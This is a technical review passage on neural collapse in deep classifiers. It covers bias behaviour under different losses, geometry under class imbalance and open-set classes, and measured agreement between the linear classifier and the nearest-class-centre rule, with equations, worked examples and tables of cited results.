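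Let κ = C√(nλ_Wλ_H), and suppose κ < 1, which again rules out penalties that are too strong. If λ_b is at most κ/(1 − κ), every bias is 1/(C(1 + λ_b)) and the class means form a simplex centred on the origin. As λ_b increases past that threshold, the biases shrink and the angles between class means decrease, approaching 90 degrees in the limit of no bias. For three classes, the angles start at 120 degrees. Massion and colleagues show that each intermediate arrangement is a shifted copy of a simplex, so subtracting the global mean always gives a simplex centred on the origin.

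In all these cases the weights are proportional to the class means, the means are equally long and the biases are equal, so the nearest-class-centre rule holds with or without a bias. For example, if there is no bias and three class means lie at equal distances along three perpendicular axes, the mean nearest to h is the one on the axis where h has its largest entry, and the linear classifier picks the same class.

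### Biases under cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy

Adding the same constant to every bias changes neither the cross-entropy loss nor the prediction. Any common value of the biases is therefore optimal if λ_b is zero, but the common value must be zero if λ_b is positive.

Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It turns each score into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and charges

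$$-\log\sigma(s_y)-\sum_{c\ne y}\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s_c)\bigr)$$

for an example whose right class is y. Li and colleagues proved that its minima have the same simplex geometry, self-dual weights and equal biases. But the common bias now has exactly one optimal value, because raising all the scores together changes every answer. When λ_b is zero, their equation for that value reduces to

$$\sigma(s_{\text{right}})+(C-1)\,\sigma(s_{\text{wrong}})=1$$

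where s_right is the score of the right class and s_wrong the score of any other. Nothing in the loss forces the C probabilities for an example to add up to 1, yet at the minimum they do.

For the nearest-class-centre rule this difference doesn't matter, and both losses lead to the rule.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction about biases on ResNet18 networks trained to read handwritten digits, with λ_b = 0 and average starting biases from 0 to 10. (They subtract the bias from the score, so their figures have the opposite sign to b_c.) With cross-entropy, the average barely changed, moving from 0 to −0.02 and from 10 to 9.98. With binary cross-entropy and the AdamW optimiser, which adapts its step sizes, the average ended at 5.24 wherever it started. With binary cross-entropy and plain stochastic gradient descent, it ended between 3.08 and 7.49 depending on the start, so those networks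 had probably not reached the minimum after 100 passes through the data.

The AdamW networks fit the equation closely. Their scores before the bias averaged 9.31 for the right class and −1.03 for each wrong one. Subtracting 5.24 and applying the sigmoid gives probabilities of 0.983 and 0.0019, and 0.983 + 9 × 0.0019 = 1.000.

Differences between the classes' biases could make a network depart from the nearest-class-centre rule. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18 with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with all three λs at 0.0005. The ten biases had a standard deviation of 0.043 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.004 with AdamW. In the network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the right class led every other by about 6.3 points on average, so the lead changes by about 12.7 points between one class mean and another. If everything else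 is as the theory predicts, a difference of 0.1 between two biases moves the border by less than 1% of the distance between the means. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the standard deviation with stochastic gradient descent was 0.24, and a difference of twice that would move the border by about 3%. Shifts this small should cause few disagreements with the rule, but this is an inference from the biases, because Li and colleagues measured the first three properties of neural collapse and not the agreement rate.

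The definite bias of binary cross-entropy also helps when all images must share a single threshold. Li and colleagues counted an image as correct only if this threshold separated the score of its true class from the scores of the other classes. On ImageNet, ResNet50 met this standard for 67% of images when trained with binary cross-entropy and 34% when trained with cross-entropy. Its ordinary accuracy was almost the same with both losses, at 77.1% and 76.7% respectively.

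### Weight decay on the classifier alone

Every minimum described so far depends on a penalty on large features. *Neural Collapse by Design* argues that the usual combination of cross-entropy and weight decay on the classifier lets features grow without limit. For any features and weights that classify the training data correctly without biases, dividing every weight by t and multiplying every feature by t² multiplies the scores by t and divides the weight penalty by t². As t grows, the cross-entropy and the weight penalty both approach zero, so the objective approaches its lower bound of zero without ever reaching it.

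Rescaling leaves the shape of the features unchanged, so the scatter within each class stays the same relative to the distances between class means. For example, with class means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule disagree about the point (0.6, 1). After rescaling, they disagree about (0.6t², t²) instead. The disagreement never shrinks, even as the objective goes to zero.

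The argument is sound when features are treated as free variables but weaker for real networks, where features can grow only if the earlier layers produce larger outputs. The standard training objective, as Zhu and colleagues write it, penalises the weights of every layer. The theorems hold because large features are penalised, and the strength of that penalty in a given network is an empirical question.

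*Neural Collapse by Design* avoids this problem by using losses that ignore the lengths of features and weight vectors. An older loss of this kind, NormFace, rescales each feature and each weight vector to length 1 and drops the biases. The paper adds two more. NTCE compares each class's weight vector with all the examples in a batch, whereas cross-entropy compares each example with all the weight vectors. NONL does the same as NTCE but leaves examples of the same class out of the comparison. The paper proves that in the unconstrained features model all three losses have only collapsed minima. The nearest-class-centre rule then follows for rescaled features.

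The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet50 on the ImageNet datasets when trained with each loss.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.6 | 72.1 | 84.4 | 75.4 |
| NormFace | 94.8 | 72.4 | 84.4 | 76.4 |
| NTCE | 94.7 | 72.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| NONL | 94.9 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 76.5 |

The new losses improved accuracy only slightly but changed the geometry a lot. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the average squared distance between a feature and its class's weight vector was 0.83 with cross-entropy and 0.01 with NTCE. The class means effectively occupied 57 of the 99 dimensions available to them with cross-entropy, and all 99 with either new loss. The evidence on variability collapse is weaker. The paper reports that the scatter within classes covers about 11 directions with NONL and 96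 with cross-entropy, but the number of directions doesn't measure the size of the scatter.

These results fit the diagnosis. Li and colleagues, who did penalise the features, found that the collapse measures approached zero on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Neural Collapse by Design* uses the label NC4 for equal biases and doesn't measure how often the linear classifier picks the nearest class mean. Its closest test uses supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network without a classifier to give similar features to examples of the same class. Researchers usually then discard the network's last few layers and train a linear classifier on the output of the rest. The paper instead kept those layers and used the class means as the classifier's weight vectors, without further training. Accuracy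 was the same as with the usual method on three datasets and higher on ImageNet-100 (86.8% against 84.8%). However, picking the class mean with the largest dot product is the nearest-class-centre rule only if the means are equally long, and two classifiers can be equally accurate but make different predictions.

### Other targets for the classes

Squared loss needs a target vector for each class. This is usually 1 for that class and 0 for the others, but that choice is only a convention. Massion and colleagues studied other targets. When classes are equal in size, features still collapse onto their class means whatever the targets are, and a bias without a penalty settles at the average target.

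Self-duality can fail, though. If the same rotation or reflection Q is applied to every target, the best weights and biases are transformed by Q too, but the best features do not change, so the weight vectors no longer point along their class means. Massion and colleagues prove a weaker property for balanced classes, that the weights still match the means up to a rotation or reflection.

They don't prove anything about the nearest-class-centre rule for such targets, but one can work it out from their result. The simplest Q swaps the targets of two classes. The network then gives its highest score to class 2 on every training example of class 1, and to class 1 on every training example of class 2, so picking the highest score contradicts the nearest-class-centre rule on all these examples. If we instead pick the class whose target is nearest to the network's output, the choice agrees with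 the nearest-class-centre rule at every point. This works for any Q, because rotations and reflections preserve distances, and for the usual targets the nearest target is the one with the highest score.

### Networks that have to compute their features

The free-features assumption leaves out the training data, but in a small network the data can make collapse impossible. Hong and Ling studied two-layer networks in which each feature entry is the larger of β·x and 0, for an input x and a learned vector β. They kept the penalty on features and weights. If non-negative class means are at right angles, no two of them can be positive in the same entry, so each entry is positive for at most one class. Collapse then requires, for every class c, a vector β_c such that β_c·x = 1 for all inputs in the class and β_c·x ≤ 0 for all others.

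If no such vectors exist, making the network wider doesn't help. They can't exist when no linear classifier can separate the classes, and they generally don't exist when an input has fewer entries than a class has examples. They always exist when the inputs are linearly independent, which requires each input to have at least as many entries as there are examples in total. Adding a third layer removes this limitation if the first layer is wide enough.

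Training can take a long time to reach collapse even when collapse is optimal. Hong and Ling trained three-layer networks, with a fixed random first layer, on 500 images from each of ten classes of clothing. With 20,000 neurons in the first layer and 100,000 passes through the data, the class means and weights still deviated from the predicted geometry by around one part in a thousand. For deeper networks, *Neural Collapse by Design* cites proofs by Súkeník and colleagues that justify the free-features model for ResNets and transformers, but notes that these proofs don't describe how training proceeds.

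Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, analysed the course of training in two-layer networks without biases or weight decay, under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They made the strong assumptions that inputs from the same class point in broadly similar directions, that inputs from different classes point in opposing ones, and that the weights start very small. Under these assumptions, the features of each class collapse onto a single direction but keep different lengths. The class directions are at right angles, and each class's weight vector is a multiple of that class's direction, minus the average of these multiples over all classes.

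The nearest-class-centre rule can fail even when each class has collapsed perfectly. Suppose every training input of class 1 is the number 4 and every training input of class 2 is −1. By the theorem's formulas, and up to a common scale, the class means are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the network picks class 1 when half the first entry exceeds the second. A new input of 0.5 has the feature (0.25, 0), so the network puts it in class 1. But this feature is 1.75 from the class 1 mean and 1.03 from the class 2 mean, so the nearest-class-centre rule puts it in class 2. The network's border lies at 0, while the rule's lies at 1.5, halfway between the two training inputs. The borders differ because the class means have unequal lengths and the network has no biases to make up for it.

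*Mathematical Guarantees of Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Loss Through Neural Collapse* (Pan, 2023) considers networks of any depth that have no biases in the last layer and use batch normalisation, which fixes the average and spread of each feature entry across a batch. With weight decay, any such network whose loss is close enough to the optimum must have features whose average cosine is near 1 within a class and near −1/(C − 1) between classes. This result doesn't assume free features or an exact minimum, and stronger weight decay tightens the guarantee. Weight decay on the learned spread probably also stops the features from growing without limit. But cosines ignore length, so this guarantee also doesn't establish that the class means are equally long, and the nearest-class-centre rule doesn't follow from it alone.

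### Unseen inputs and unfinished training

At an exact minimum of the unconstrained features model, the weights, biases and class means make the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule agree on every possible feature, including those of inputs the network has never seen. This agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Hong and Ling analysed a collapsed network with two neurons and class means (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network picks the class with the larger entry, so it always agrees with the nearest-class-centre rule. Its error on new inputs still approaches one half when the noise in the inputs is large compared with the distance between the classes. Much of that error is unavoidable because the noise makes the classes overlap, but the error can be this high even with perfect collapse and perfect agreement on the training data.

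A real network stops training before it reaches the minimum, so its borders differ slightly from the rule's. The network and the rule disagree on inputs whose features fall between the two sets of borders. The model can't be used to estimate how many unseen inputs do, because it includes only the features of the training examples.

The positions of training features are a poor guide to the positions of test features. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent, without data augmentation. The network classified 99.95% of the training images correctly but 34.6% of the test images, so about two thirds of the test features were on the wrong side of at least one of its decision boundaries.

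## What theory predicts when classes differ in size

Every minimum described so far depends on all classes having the same number of examples, which is rare in real datasets. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) mentions a photograph dataset in which common scene types have about eight times as many images as rare ones, and a dataset of labelled words in which the ratio can exceed 100. With unequal classes, theory still predicts that the features of each class collapse onto their mean, but the weights, biases and class means generally no longer meet the conditions for the nearest-class-centre rule.

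### How class size enters the objective

Let n_c be the number of examples in class c and N the total. Once the features have collapsed, the objective of the unconstrained features model is

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,\mathcal L(\mu_c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_c\|w_c\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_c n_c\|\mu_c\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\sum_c b_c^2$$

Class size appears in the loss and in the feature penalty, because every example has its own feature. It doesn't appear in the weight penalty, because each class has one weight vector regardless of its size.

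Suppose class c is to have the score s at its own mean. The cheapest way to get it is to point w_c and μ_c in the same direction, with lengths

$$\|w_c\|^2=s\sqrt{\frac{n_c\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}},\qquad \|\mu_c\|^2=s\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{n_c\lambda_H}}$$

and the penalties then come to s√(n_cλ_Wλ_H). Compare two classes, one nine times as large as the other. For the same score, the larger class has a squared weight length three times as great and a squared mean length a third as great. Its score costs three times as much in penalties but counts nine times as much in the loss, so training pushes it higher. This sketch ignores the interactions between classes, but the exact solutions mostly follow the same pattern.

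The biases also shift. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, show that at the minimum

$$\lambda_b\,b_c=\frac{n_c}{N}-\bar p_c$$

where p̄_c is the average probability that the network gives class c over all training examples. Classes of the same size have the same bias, and classes of different sizes generally don't. If the weights were all zero, for example, the larger class would have the larger bias. The nearest-class-centre rule instead needs bias differences that match the lengths and positions of the class means.

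To see what this does to a border, take two class means μ_i and μ_j. At μ_i the score of class i leads that of class j by some amount M_i, and at μ_j class j leads by M_j. Scores are linear, so along the straight line from μ_i to μ_j the difference falls steadily from M_i to −M_j. It reaches zero at the fraction

$$\frac{M_i}{M_i+M_j}$$

of the way. The nearest-class-centre border always lies halfway. The two borders therefore cross this line at the same place only if the leads are equal, and even then they can cross it at different angles.

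### Minority collapse

Fang and colleagues studied extreme imbalance in a model with no biases and with fixed limits, instead of penalties, on the average squared length of the weights and of the features. The model has frequent classes with n_A examples each and rare classes with n_B each. In numerical solutions, the weight vectors of the rare classes moved closer together as n_A/n_B grew, and they merged into one at a finite ratio. A network in this state, called minority collapse, gives all the rare classes the same probability for any input.

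Their proof covers only the limit in which the ratio goes to infinity. Hong and Ling found the exact threshold for the penalised model with biases, when there are at least two classes in each group. The rare classes merge when

$$\sqrt{n_B}<N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

If two rare classes are merged and we move their weight vectors a small distance a each in opposite directions along an unused axis, and their features a distance m each in the same way, the loss falls by about 2(n_B/N)am. The penalties rise by λ_W a² + n_Bλ_H m², which is at least 2am√(n_Bλ_Wλ_H). Separating the classes therefore lowers the objective only if n_B/N is greater than √(n_Bλ_Wλ_H), which is the threshold rearranged.

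Adding examples of the frequent classes increases N, so it can merge the rare classes even if the number of rare examples stays the same. With five frequent classes, five rare classes of 100 examples each and √(λ_Wλ_H) = 0.005, the rare classes start to merge when each frequent class has 300 examples, only three times as many as each rare class.

Hong and Ling tested this on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a direct penalty on the features and no other weight decay. The rare classes merged where the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that all classes merge when √n_A falls below the same limit, but this prediction was less accurate. With three frequent classes of 500 images and seven rare ones of 100, the predicted total collapse was at √(λ_Wλ_H) = 0.0102, but the networks collapsed between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

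In ordinary training, the weight vectors of the rare classes become parallel only at much greater imbalance. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet18 with seven frequent classes and the common weight decay of 0.0005. The rare classes' vectors became parallel at an imbalance ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left one or two images in each rare class. In a VGG13 network, stronger weight decay caused this collapse at a lower ratio.

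Doubling every class doubles N but multiplies √n_B by only 1.41, so the threshold implies that, with fixed penalties, enough extra data would eventually merge the rare classes at any ratio of class sizes. This happens because the model penalises each example's feature separately. Weight decay on a network's earlier layers doesn't grow with the number of examples, so this prediction probably doesn't carry over to real networks. Hong and Ling also analysed the case in which N√(λ_Wλ_H) stays constant as the classes grow at a fixed ratio. The scores at the class means then approach the simplex pattern of balanced data, with an error of order 1/log N.

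Minority collapse doesn't by itself make the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule disagree. In the model, two classes with the same weight vector and bias have the same best feature, so their means coincide and neither method can tell the rare classes apart. In a real network the means need not coincide exactly, and the nearest-class-centre rule could still separate classes that the linear classifier has merged. After minority collapse, the network can't classify all its training examples correctly, so it is not in the terminal phase of training.

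### Equal leads but tilted borders

When penalties are very weak, no classes merge. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) solved the max-margin problem for weights and features together, minimising the lengths of both. They allowed features of any sign and left out biases.

With C classes, the solution gives every training example a score of 1 − 1/C for its own class and −1/C for each other class, whatever the class sizes. This solution is called simplex-encoded-label interpolation, or SELI. The scores follow the same pattern for every class, but the lengths and angles of the vectors that produce them depend on class size. For example, suppose there are ten classes, and five of them are frequent, each with 100 times as many examples as a rare class. The formulas give the frequent classes weight vectors 2.4 times as long as the rare ones', and the rare classes means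 2.9 times as long as the frequent ones'. The angle between two frequent classes' weight vectors is about 98 degrees, and the angle between two rare ones' is 70 degrees. When the classes are balanced, all these angles are 96 degrees.

In the SELI geometry, each training feature scores exactly 1 higher for its own class than for any other. The classifier's border between two classes therefore crosses the line between their means at the midpoint, as the nearest-class-centre border does. But for a frequent and a rare class, the two borders cross at an angle. Calculating this angle from the SELI formulas for ten classes gives 29 degrees when the frequent class is 10 times the size of the rare one, and 53 degrees when it is 100 times the size. The two methods agree at every training feature and, as long as no third class intervenes, everywhere on the line between two means. They disagree in the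 wedges between the two borders.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that, with more than two classes of unequal size, no fixed positive penalty produces the exact SELI geometry. The solutions only approach it as the penalties shrink to zero. ResNet18 networks that they trained far past zero training error came closer to SELI than to the simplex, although the match to SELI worsened as the imbalance grew.

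### A worked case with ReLU features

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, added the condition that features can't be negative, as in a ResNet. Their theorem is for cross-entropy with fixed penalties, no biases and at least as many feature entries as classes. It gives everything in closed form. The lead at the mean of class c is

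$$M_c=\log\left[(C-1)\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_c}}{N\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{C}\lambda_W\lambda_H}}-1\right)\right]$$

or zero if this isn't positive. The class means are at right angles to one another, with lengths and weight vectors

$$\|\mu_c\|^2=\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\lambda_W}{C\,\lambda_H n_c}}\,M_c,\qquad w_c=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W C(C-1)}}\left(C\sqrt{n_c}\,\mu_c-\sum_k\sqrt{n_k}\,\mu_k\right)$$

If all classes have the same size, each w_c is proportional to μ_c − μ_G, which is ordinary self-duality. The factors √n_c break this proportionality when class sizes differ.

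Suppose there are two classes with 900 and 100 examples, and that λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.0001. The formulas give

| | Frequent class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 900 | 100 |
| Class mean | (0.937, 0) | (0, 1.350) |
| Weight vector | (1.987, −0.954) | (−1.987, 0.954) |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Lead at the class mean | 3.72 | 2.58 |

On the line from the frequent class's mean to the rare class's mean, the linear classifier's boundary is 3.72/(3.72 + 2.58), or 59%, of the way along, and the nearest-class-centre boundary is at 50%. A feature 55% of the way along is (0.422, 0.742). It scores 0.13 for the frequent class and −0.13 for the rare one, so the linear classifier picks the frequent class. It is 0.90 from the frequent mean and 0.74 from the rare mean, so the nearest-class-centre rule picks the rare class.

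The disagreement concerns only features away from the class means, such as those of unseen inputs. It doesn't affect training examples, whose features exactly equal their class means.

The borders also meet at about 30 degrees, so adjusting the biases couldn't make the two methods agree everywhere. On short features the disagreement can reverse. For example, the feature (0.1, 0.3) scores higher for the rare class but is closer to the frequent class's mean.

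How far the border shifts depends on the penalties. With the same class sizes, the formula for the leads gives:

| √(λ_Wλ_H) | Lead, frequent class | Lead, rare class | Classifier's border, from the frequent mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8.35 | 7.25 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 3.72 | 2.58 | 59% |
| 0.005 | 2.01 | 0.60 | 77% |
| 0.0071 | 1.60 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the rare class's mean has shrunk to the origin. As the penalties approach zero, the border returns to the halfway point, but the angle between the borders stays near 30 degrees.

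Dang and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, VGG11 and ResNet18 on unbalanced subsets of four image collections. During training, the weights and class means approached the predicted arrangement. They did not measure how often the linear classifier chose the class with the nearest mean.

### Where the predictions conflict

The theorems differ in what they assume, and some of their predictions can't all hold for one network.

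| Work | What training minimises | Features | Biases | Prediction for unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Cross-entropy with limits on average lengths | Any sign | None | Rare weight vectors merge as the ratio grows |
| Hong and Ling | Cross-entropy with fixed penalties | Any sign | Penalised | Rare classes merge below an exact size |
| Thrampoulidis and colleagues | Lengths of weights and features, with a lead of at least 1 | Any sign | None | Equal leads, tilted borders |
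| Dang and colleagues | Cross-entropy with fixed penalties | Non-negative | None | Borders shift towards rare means and tilt |

Minority collapse and SELI are consistent, although the rare classes merge at a finite ratio in the first and never merge in the second. The class size below which classes merge goes to zero as the penalties do, so in that limit the rare classes stay apart at any finite ratio.

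The predictions depend on whether features can be negative. With only two classes, SELI, which allows negative features, gives the ordinary simplex at any imbalance, and the linear classifier matches the nearest-class-centre rule everywhere. With non-negative features, the example with class sizes of 900 and 100 keeps its tilt of about 30 degrees however weak the penalties are. ResNet features can't be negative, so the prediction for non-negative features is more relevant to a bias-free ResNet.

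The theories also differ on which class means are longer. In SELI, rare classes always have longer means. Dang and colleagues point out that this isn't always true under cross-entropy with non-negative features. In the example, the rare-class mean is longer when √(λ_Wλ_H) is 0.001 and slightly shorter when it is 0.005.

The geometry also depends on the loss. Dang and colleagues report that squared loss makes the weight vectors orthogonal, while cross-entropy does not. They also cite a result that a supervised contrastive loss with non-negative features of length 1 gives orthogonal class means of equal length, however imbalanced the classes are.

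Hong and Ling write that when the classes grow at a fixed ratio, the weights and class means return to a simplex along with the scores. This looks mistaken for the weights and means. Their own formula multiplies the scores of class c by √n_c before factorising them to obtain the weights, so the effect of class size remains. For ten classes and a ratio of 2, the limiting weights and means are those of SELI, with a tilt of about 9 degrees between frequent and rare classes. Hong and Ling's ResNet18 experiment at this ratio measured only the angles between score vectors, which approached the simplex value.

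### Averaging the loss within each class first

The usual loss is an average over all examples, so a class with nine times as many examples counts nine times as much. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, instead average the loss within each class and then average the class results:

$$\frac1C\sum_c\frac1{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\mathcal L(h_{i,c})$$

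This amounts to weighting each example by 1/n_c. The theorem assumes features and weight vectors of length 1, at least C − 1 feature entries and at least one example in every class. A fixed factor γ multiplies the dot products before the biases are added. At the minimum of either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy, whatever the class sizes, every feature equals its class's weight vector, the weight vectors form a simplex, and all the biases are equal. The linear classifier then agrees with the nearest-class-centre rule at every point in feature space.

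Fang and colleagues proved that in their model, repeating each example from the rare classes r times has the same effect as having r times as many examples from those classes. Repeating them until the classes are equal in size therefore restores equal angles between the weight vectors.

Both results assume a limit on feature length that doesn't weigh more heavily on large classes. The theorem of Li and colleagues fixes every feature's length, and the model of Fang and colleagues averages squared lengths within each class. If the penalty is instead summed over examples, as in the model of Dang and colleagues, averaging the loss by class overcorrects. For the two classes of 900 and 100 examples, with √(λ_Wλ_H) = 0.001, the leads become 3.12 for the frequent class and 4.24 for the rare one. The border moves from 59% to 42% of the way, crossing the midpoint. The right correction therefore depends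 on how training limits feature length.

Li and colleagues tested their theorem on ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, trained without weight decay on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has up to 100 times as many images as the smallest. For ResNet18 with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, the average cosine between a class mean and its own weight vector was 0.984, compared with a predicted value of 1. The average cosine between a class mean and another class's weight vector was −0.109, compared with a predicted −0.111.

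The biases had a standard deviation of 0.035. With γ = 8, the predicted lead at each mean is 8.9, so a bias difference of two standard deviations (0.07) would move a border by less than half a per cent of the distance between the means. This is an inference from the biases, since the paper reports no agreement rates.

With the ordinary average and binary cross-entropy at the same ratio, the cosines between different classes ran from about −0.3 among the frequent classes to about 0.1 among the rare ones, while averaging by class kept them within 0.024 of each other. A symmetric geometry doesn't guarantee the best accuracy, though. In the FashionMNIST experiments of Fang and colleagues, at a ratio of 1,000, repeating the rare examples until the classes were equal in size never gave the best test accuracy.

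### Classes with no training examples

Weighting by 1/n_c is impossible for a class with no examples. Some systems still give such classes a weight vector and a bias, to leave room for kinds of input that training didn't cover, a setting called open-set recognition. Li and colleagues analysed it with the same features and weight vectors of length 1, averaging the loss over the C₁ classes that do have examples. They assume C₁ is at least 2 and features have at least C₁ entries.

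As the loss approaches its lower limit, the classes with examples form the simplex for C₁ classes, with weight vectors along their means and equal biases. The weight vectors of the empty classes merge into one, at right angles to all the others, and the biases of these classes fall without bound relative to the rest. These results hold for both losses, although with cross-entropy the right angles appear only in the limit. Before that, the merged vector points directly away from the average of the class means.

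The weight vectors of the empty classes merge because they all receive the same gradient. Every example pushes them away equally, and no example pulls any of them towards itself. In a vision transformer trained on 50 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average cosine between the 50 empty weight vectors exceeded 0.998 after 50 passes through the data.

An empty class has no class mean, so the nearest-class-centre rule can never pick it. In the limit, the linear classifier never picks it either, because the empty classes' bias falls, and the two methods agree on every feature. Before the limit, they may disagree. A feature pointing along the empty classes' merged weight vector has a dot product of 1 with that vector and 0 with every other weight vector, so the linear classifier assigns it to an empty class unless the empty classes' bias is lower than the others' by more than γ.

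Training can also end well short of the theorem's limit. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 with cross-entropy on three classes of CIFAR-10, leaving the other seven empty. After 1,000 passes through the data, the average cosine between the empty classes' weight vectors was 0.56, compared with a limit of 1. The average cosine between the trained classes' weight vectors was −0.43, compared with a limit of −0.5. With binary cross-entropy, the two averages were 0.999 and −0.500.

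## Measured agreement in image classifiers, on training and unseen images

Only a count on unseen images can show how closely a real network follows the nearest-class-centre rule.

### The 2020 measurements

Papyan and colleagues made that count on seven image datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and STL10 have ten classes each, CIFAR-100 has a hundred, and ImageNet has a thousand. They equalised class sizes where needed, keeping 5,000 images per class of MNIST, 4,600 of SVHN and 600 of ImageNet. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images, so each network saw identical pictures on every pass, which makes them easier to memorise.

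They trained three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each dataset, choosing the number of layers in trial runs. For each pairing of dataset and network type, they tried 25 learning rates (which set the size of the training steps), or 10 on ImageNet, for a total of 480 trained networks. From each pairing they kept the network with the lowest test error at the end of training, so their figures describe 21 networks.

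For each of the 21 networks, Papyan and colleagues plot the share of test images on which the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule pick different classes, with class means computed from the training images. They report that this disagreement "tends to zero" as training goes on. They don't tabulate the final values, so the study is much better evidence that disagreement falls during training than it is for the agreement rate of any one network.

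On the harder datasets, near-total agreement would mean that the network and the nearest-class-centre rule make many of the same mistakes. The DenseNet trained on ImageNet finished with a test accuracy of 62.4%, so a rule that agreed with it on every test image would put the other 37.6% of images in the same wrong classes as the network.

The study also compared test accuracy, in per cent, at the first point where training error reached zero and at the end of training.

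| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
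| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, and the median change across all 21 was +0.35 percentage points. It fell for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for two of the three ImageNet networks. The comparison is biased towards a rise because Papyan and colleagues picked each learning rate by the test error at the end of training, which made runs that peaked early and then declined less likely to be picked.

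The table also doesn't show a link between accuracy and agreement with the rule. The ImageNet DenseNet's accuracy fell 2.66 points while its disagreement with the rule was reportedly shrinking.

### The same experiment with squared loss

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, repeated the experiment with squared loss, using the same kinds of network and the same tuning on five of the datasets. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared loss needs an extra rescaling to work well with many classes. Disagreement on test images again fell during training, and they again report it as curves. For the ResNet and the DenseNet trained on STL10, some measures approached neural collapse more slowly than in the other networks, or moved in ways not seen in them. Han and colleagues guess that STL10's larger images make the training problem harder.

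Test accuracy rose after zero training error in 14 of the 15 networks. The median change across all 15 was a gain of 0.96 percentage points. The ResNet on SVHN gained the most, from 85.18% to 92.65%. Only the DenseNet on SVHN fell, from 95.61% to 95.23%.

Han and colleagues also measured how far each trained linear classifier was from the best possible one for its features. They split the squared loss into the part that the best classifier would incur and the extra part caused by deviating from it, which became negligible early in training. The squared-loss proof assumes that the linear classifier is optimal for its features, and this was nearly true in these networks. Any remaining disagreement with the rule therefore probably came from the features, because they still scattered unevenly or their means did not quite form a simplex.

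They then examined the features of test images in both their own networks and the cross-entropy networks of 2020. Test features collapsed much more slowly than training features and ended up more scattered, with the final scatter roughly increasing with the difficulty of the dataset. They also report that the other parts of neural collapse behave similarly on test data. The match with the rule should therefore be least complete on the hard datasets.

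### Optimisers and weight decay

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, started 3,888 training runs of two small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate, the weight decay and the momentum (how much of the previous steps carries over into the next). They discarded the runs in which strong weight decay kept the network from learning.

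The collapse measures reached low values within ordinary training times only with weight decay, and the way the optimiser applied it also mattered. Adam and AdamW both rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, but Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before this rescaling, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. Among runs with over 99% training accuracy, Zhao and colleagues compared the run from each optimiser whose weights best matched its class means. AdamW's features had collapsed as tightly as any, and their means were the closest to a simplex, but the measured distance between its weights and class means was 0.49, against 0.17 for Adam and 0.13 for stochastic gradient descent.

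They trace this to the sum of the weight vectors. With cross-entropy, the gradient for w_c on one example is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the probability the network gives class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both p_c and y_c add up to 1 over the classes, so the gradients for all the weight vectors add up to zero. The cross-entropy gradient therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially.

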